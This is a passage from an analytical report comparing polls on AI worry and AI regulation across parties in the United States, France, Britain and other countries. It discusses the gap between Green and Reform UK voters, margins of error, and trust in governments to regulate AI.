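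Participants supported all six policies that Engagious described in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Conservatives were also more concerned about China, and some of the men feared that China would carry on unrestrained if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

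## Evidence from Britain and other countries

The American party gap on AI reversed around the time that Donald Trump, who promotes the technology, returned to the presidency. Other countries have different leaders and parties, so polls there can help test two explanations for the gap. If worry about AI grows out of environmentalism, Green voters should be more worried than others on the left. American polls include too few Green voters to check this, but the Green Party now has substantial support in Britain. If the gap comes from American politics, other countries should have no party gap or a different one.

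### The same questions in six countries

Politico's poll of 13–15 September 2026 also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 45% to 51% wanted to pause development of more powerful systems. It also reports Politico's observation that wariness about AI crosses party lines, especially in Europe and Canada, while political differences are more noticeable in the United States.

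Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* gives French support for a pause by party:

| Group | Wants to pause advanced AI |
|---|---|
| New Popular Front (left-wing alliance) | 56% |
| Ensemble (centrist alliance) | 51% |
| National Rally (right-wing populist) | 48% |
| Harris voters (US) | 58% |
| Trump voters (US) | 44% |

The left was more likely than the right to want a pause in both France and the United States. The gap was 7 points in France, half the American gap of 14, and National Rally voters were as likely to want a pause as French people in general. That fits Politico's observation, but the difference between the two countries could be due to chance. If about 400 of the French respondents supported each of the two parties, the margin of error on the French gap would be about 7 points before allowing for weighting. The two countries'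 gaps differ by 7 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 9.

The French figures cannot show whether Green voters stand out, because the New Popular Front combines the Greens with socialists and the radical left. On a related question, 50% of French men and 31% of French women refused to let France fall behind in AI for the sake of safety, a much wider gap than the one between parties on a pause.

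European voters were also hearing different things from their politicians than Americans were. Ursula von der Leyen, the centre-right president of the European Commission, backed a slowdown in the same month that Trump called the danger a hoax.

### Left and right in Britain

The most detailed British study of AI and politics measures people's values instead of their party. For *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used a panel run by the research institute NatCen. They placed people on a left–right scale by their answers to a standard set of questions, then compared the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third, nearly 1,100 people in each. Respondents considered eight uses of AI, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and chose their concerns about each from a list.

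| Answer | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about mental health chatbots | 68% | 59% | +9 |
| Large language models could cost jobs | 48% | 37% | +11 |
| Police facial recognition could lead to false accusations | 63% | 45% | +18 |
| AI could discriminate when deciding who gets welfare benefits | 23% | 8% | +15 |
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 76% | 70% | +6 |

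The British left was already more worried than the right about AI's effect on jobs when this study appeared in July 2025. When Pew asked Americans about jobs in August 2024, Republicans were more pessimistic than Democrats. The two questions are not equivalent, because a person can expect job losses without being concerned about them. Still, the British result suggests that worry about AI can be greater on the left without an American president making it a party issue.

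The study's findings on regulation also differ from earlier American research. Sippy and colleagues cite studies in which American conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it. In Britain, people on the right had fewer concerns about AI than people on the left but supported regulation nearly as much. Income and digital skills predicted people's views on regulation better than their politics did.

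The divide between left and right varies with what AI is used for. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score from −3 to +3. The right scored 0.8 higher than the left on AI that decides who gets welfare benefits. The difference was only 0.1 on large language models, the technology behind most recent warnings of catastrophe, and there was no difference on driverless cars.

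On a second scale, from libertarian to authoritarian, authoritarians were much more positive than libertarians about facial recognition (1.6 versus 0.7) but more negative about driverless cars (−0.9 versus −0.4). People who want a strong state may welcome AI that helps the police but dislike AI that disrupts ordinary life, so asking them about "AI" in general could hide both reactions.

### British voters by party

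Some British polls give results by party, mostly on what to do about AI. *UK AI Compass* reports how many people want to rein in the American technology billionaires behind AI, and YouGov asked about taxing work done by AI instead of humans.

| Supports | Green | Labour | Conservative | Reform UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reining in US tech billionaires | 90% | 73% | 47% | 55% |
| A tax on AI | 55–58% | 55–58% | 38% | 34% |

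Reform UK is a right-wing populist party. YouGov's range of 55% to 58% also includes voters for the centrist Liberal Democrats.

Green voters were 17 points more likely than Labour voters to want to rein in the billionaires, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The two groups differed by at most 3 points on an AI tax. If environmentalism were making Green voters more hostile to AI in general, they should have stood out on both questions. A dislike of very rich people seems a simpler explanation for the 90%, since the question about billionaires was only partly about AI.

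Majorities of both Green and Reform UK voters want to rein in the billionaires, though the two groups are 35 points apart. *UK AI Compass* calls this wish "a bipartisan view".

The parties differ less on other questions. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons viewed AI companies unfavourably, with little difference between supporters of different parties. Opinion varied far more with how much people used AI, as 34% of daily users had an unfavourable view, compared with 76% of people who had never used it. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could regulate AI effectively.

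Asking the same voters about climate would show whether these gaps are large by British standards. The Greens and Reform UK are the natural pair to compare, because climate policy is central to the Greens and Reform UK campaigns against the country's net zero target. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a 35-point gap between their voters is unusually wide for the two parties.

### The voters Labour lost

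The best British evidence on worry itself compares voters who are leaving Labour with those who are staying. *UK Compass*, the full report behind *UK AI Compass*, describes a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected the data. In the survey, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Only about 44% of 2024 Labour voters said they would vote Labour again. Those leaving the party were markedly more concerned about AI than those staying, and saw more risks in it.

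According to *UK Compass*, former Labour voters who still trusted the state to act on AI tended to move to the Greens, and those who did not tended to move to Reform UK. If worry about AI simply followed the left–right divide, the voters who moved right should have been no more worried than those who stayed. The British pattern looks more like a divide between people who are content with the governing party and people who are not.

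That would fit the idea that people worry less about AI when their own party governs. But Labour's remaining voters may worry less for other reasons. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Labour supporters use AI assistants more than supporters of any other major party, and regular users tend to like the technology better. *UK Compass* found that Labour had more support among ethnic minority respondents (25%) than white ones (16%). It also found that 30% of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI, compared with 17% of white British respondents. People who have turned against a government may also be gloomier about most things, including AI.

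Age complicates any comparison between Green and Reform UK voters. In *UK Compass*, concern rose from 63% among people aged 18 to 24 to 78% among those aged 55 and over, and Green voters are much younger on average than Reform UK voters. Suppose that 60% of Reform UK's voters and 20% of the Greens' were 55 or over, and that everyone else was as concerned as the youngest group. Age alone would then make Reform UK's voters more concerned by

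(0.60 − 0.20) × 15 = 6 points

If a poll found Green and Labour voters equally concerned, Green voters would be more worried than their age predicts, and environmentalism could be the reason. A pollster would need to compare Green and Labour voters of the same age to find out.

The age pattern may have weakened since then. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 poll in which about a third of people aged 18 to 34 said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of recent coverage, compared with almost a quarter of all adults. That coverage included warnings from people outside party politics, including King Charles, who spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands.

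### Ideology and trust in 25 countries

Pew's 2025 international survey used the same question about AI in daily life as its American series. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, with 39% in Britain and 29% in Germany. The report breaks concern down by age, gender, education, internet use and awareness of AI, but gives left–right differences only for trust in governments and the European Union (EU) to regulate AI. A left–right divide on concern as wide as the American divide on climate would surely have been worth reporting, but the report could easily have left out a gap of 5 or 10 points in some of these countries.

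The results on trust depend on whom the question names:

| Trusts this body to regulate AI effectively | Group | Share | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Australians on the right | 53% | Australians on the left | 15% |
| United States | Britons on the right | 46% | Britons on the left | 29% |
| European Union | Britons favourable to Reform UK | 46% | Britons unfavourable to Reform UK | 63% |
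| European Union | Germans favourable to the AfD | 43% | Germans unfavourable to the AfD | 78% |

In much of Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties such as the AfD (Alternative for Germany) had more trust in the United States to regulate AI than other people did, and less trust in the EU. General confidence in technology, or fear of it, could not explain both results, so their answers seem to reflect their views of the US and the EU more than their views of AI.

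Poushter and colleagues found that, in most of the places Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI. The American split under Trump, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats, fits this pattern. It therefore does not need a special American explanation, although the reversal in worry about AI might.

Levels of trust are much harder to compare. In Pew's survey, which used phone interviews in Britain, 57% of British adults had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively. Later that year, *UK Compass* found that 18% trusted the government to control AI. A real drop of 39 points in under a year is implausible, although some people may have lost trust in that time. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since "control" is more demanding than "regulate" and people often trust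 their country more than its government.

### Finding out whether Green voters fear catastrophe

In a YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. That is close to the 73% Quinnipiac found in the United States, where the parties differ on the risks of AI. Concern could be spread among the parties in almost any way and still produce national figures this high. *UK Compass* put support for Reform UK at 23%, so up to 77% of the country could be concerned even if none of the party's supporters were.

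On 10 September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked British adults whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Comparing Green voters' answers with Labour voters' would directly test whether environmentalism makes people more afraid of catastrophe. The comparison would need a large sample, because a typical British poll reaches few Green voters.

The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of comparing parties. Its survey of 2,000 people in April 2026 found that 41% were afraid of AI and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses. The researchers weighted the sample by 2024 vote, so they had the information to compare parties. *UK Compass* puts the 2024 vote at 6% for the Greens and 13% for Reform UK. A sample of 2,000 would therefore include about 120 Green voters and 260 Reform UK voters.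 The margin of error on the gap between them would be almost 11 points, so a smaller gap could be due to chance.

Larger samples and newer party labels both reduce the margin of error on the gap between parties. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 British adults about the development of AI. With the same vote shares, a sample of that size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Grouping people by current voting intention would reduce it by about as much in the King's College survey, since *UK Compass* found support of 16% for the Greens and 23% for Reform UK. But many of the new Green supporters are former Labour voters who were already unusually worried about AI. If a poll found that Green supporters were more afraid of AI than Labour supporters, the pollster would still have to work out whether environmentalism had made them more afraid or whether worried people had moved to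 the Greens.
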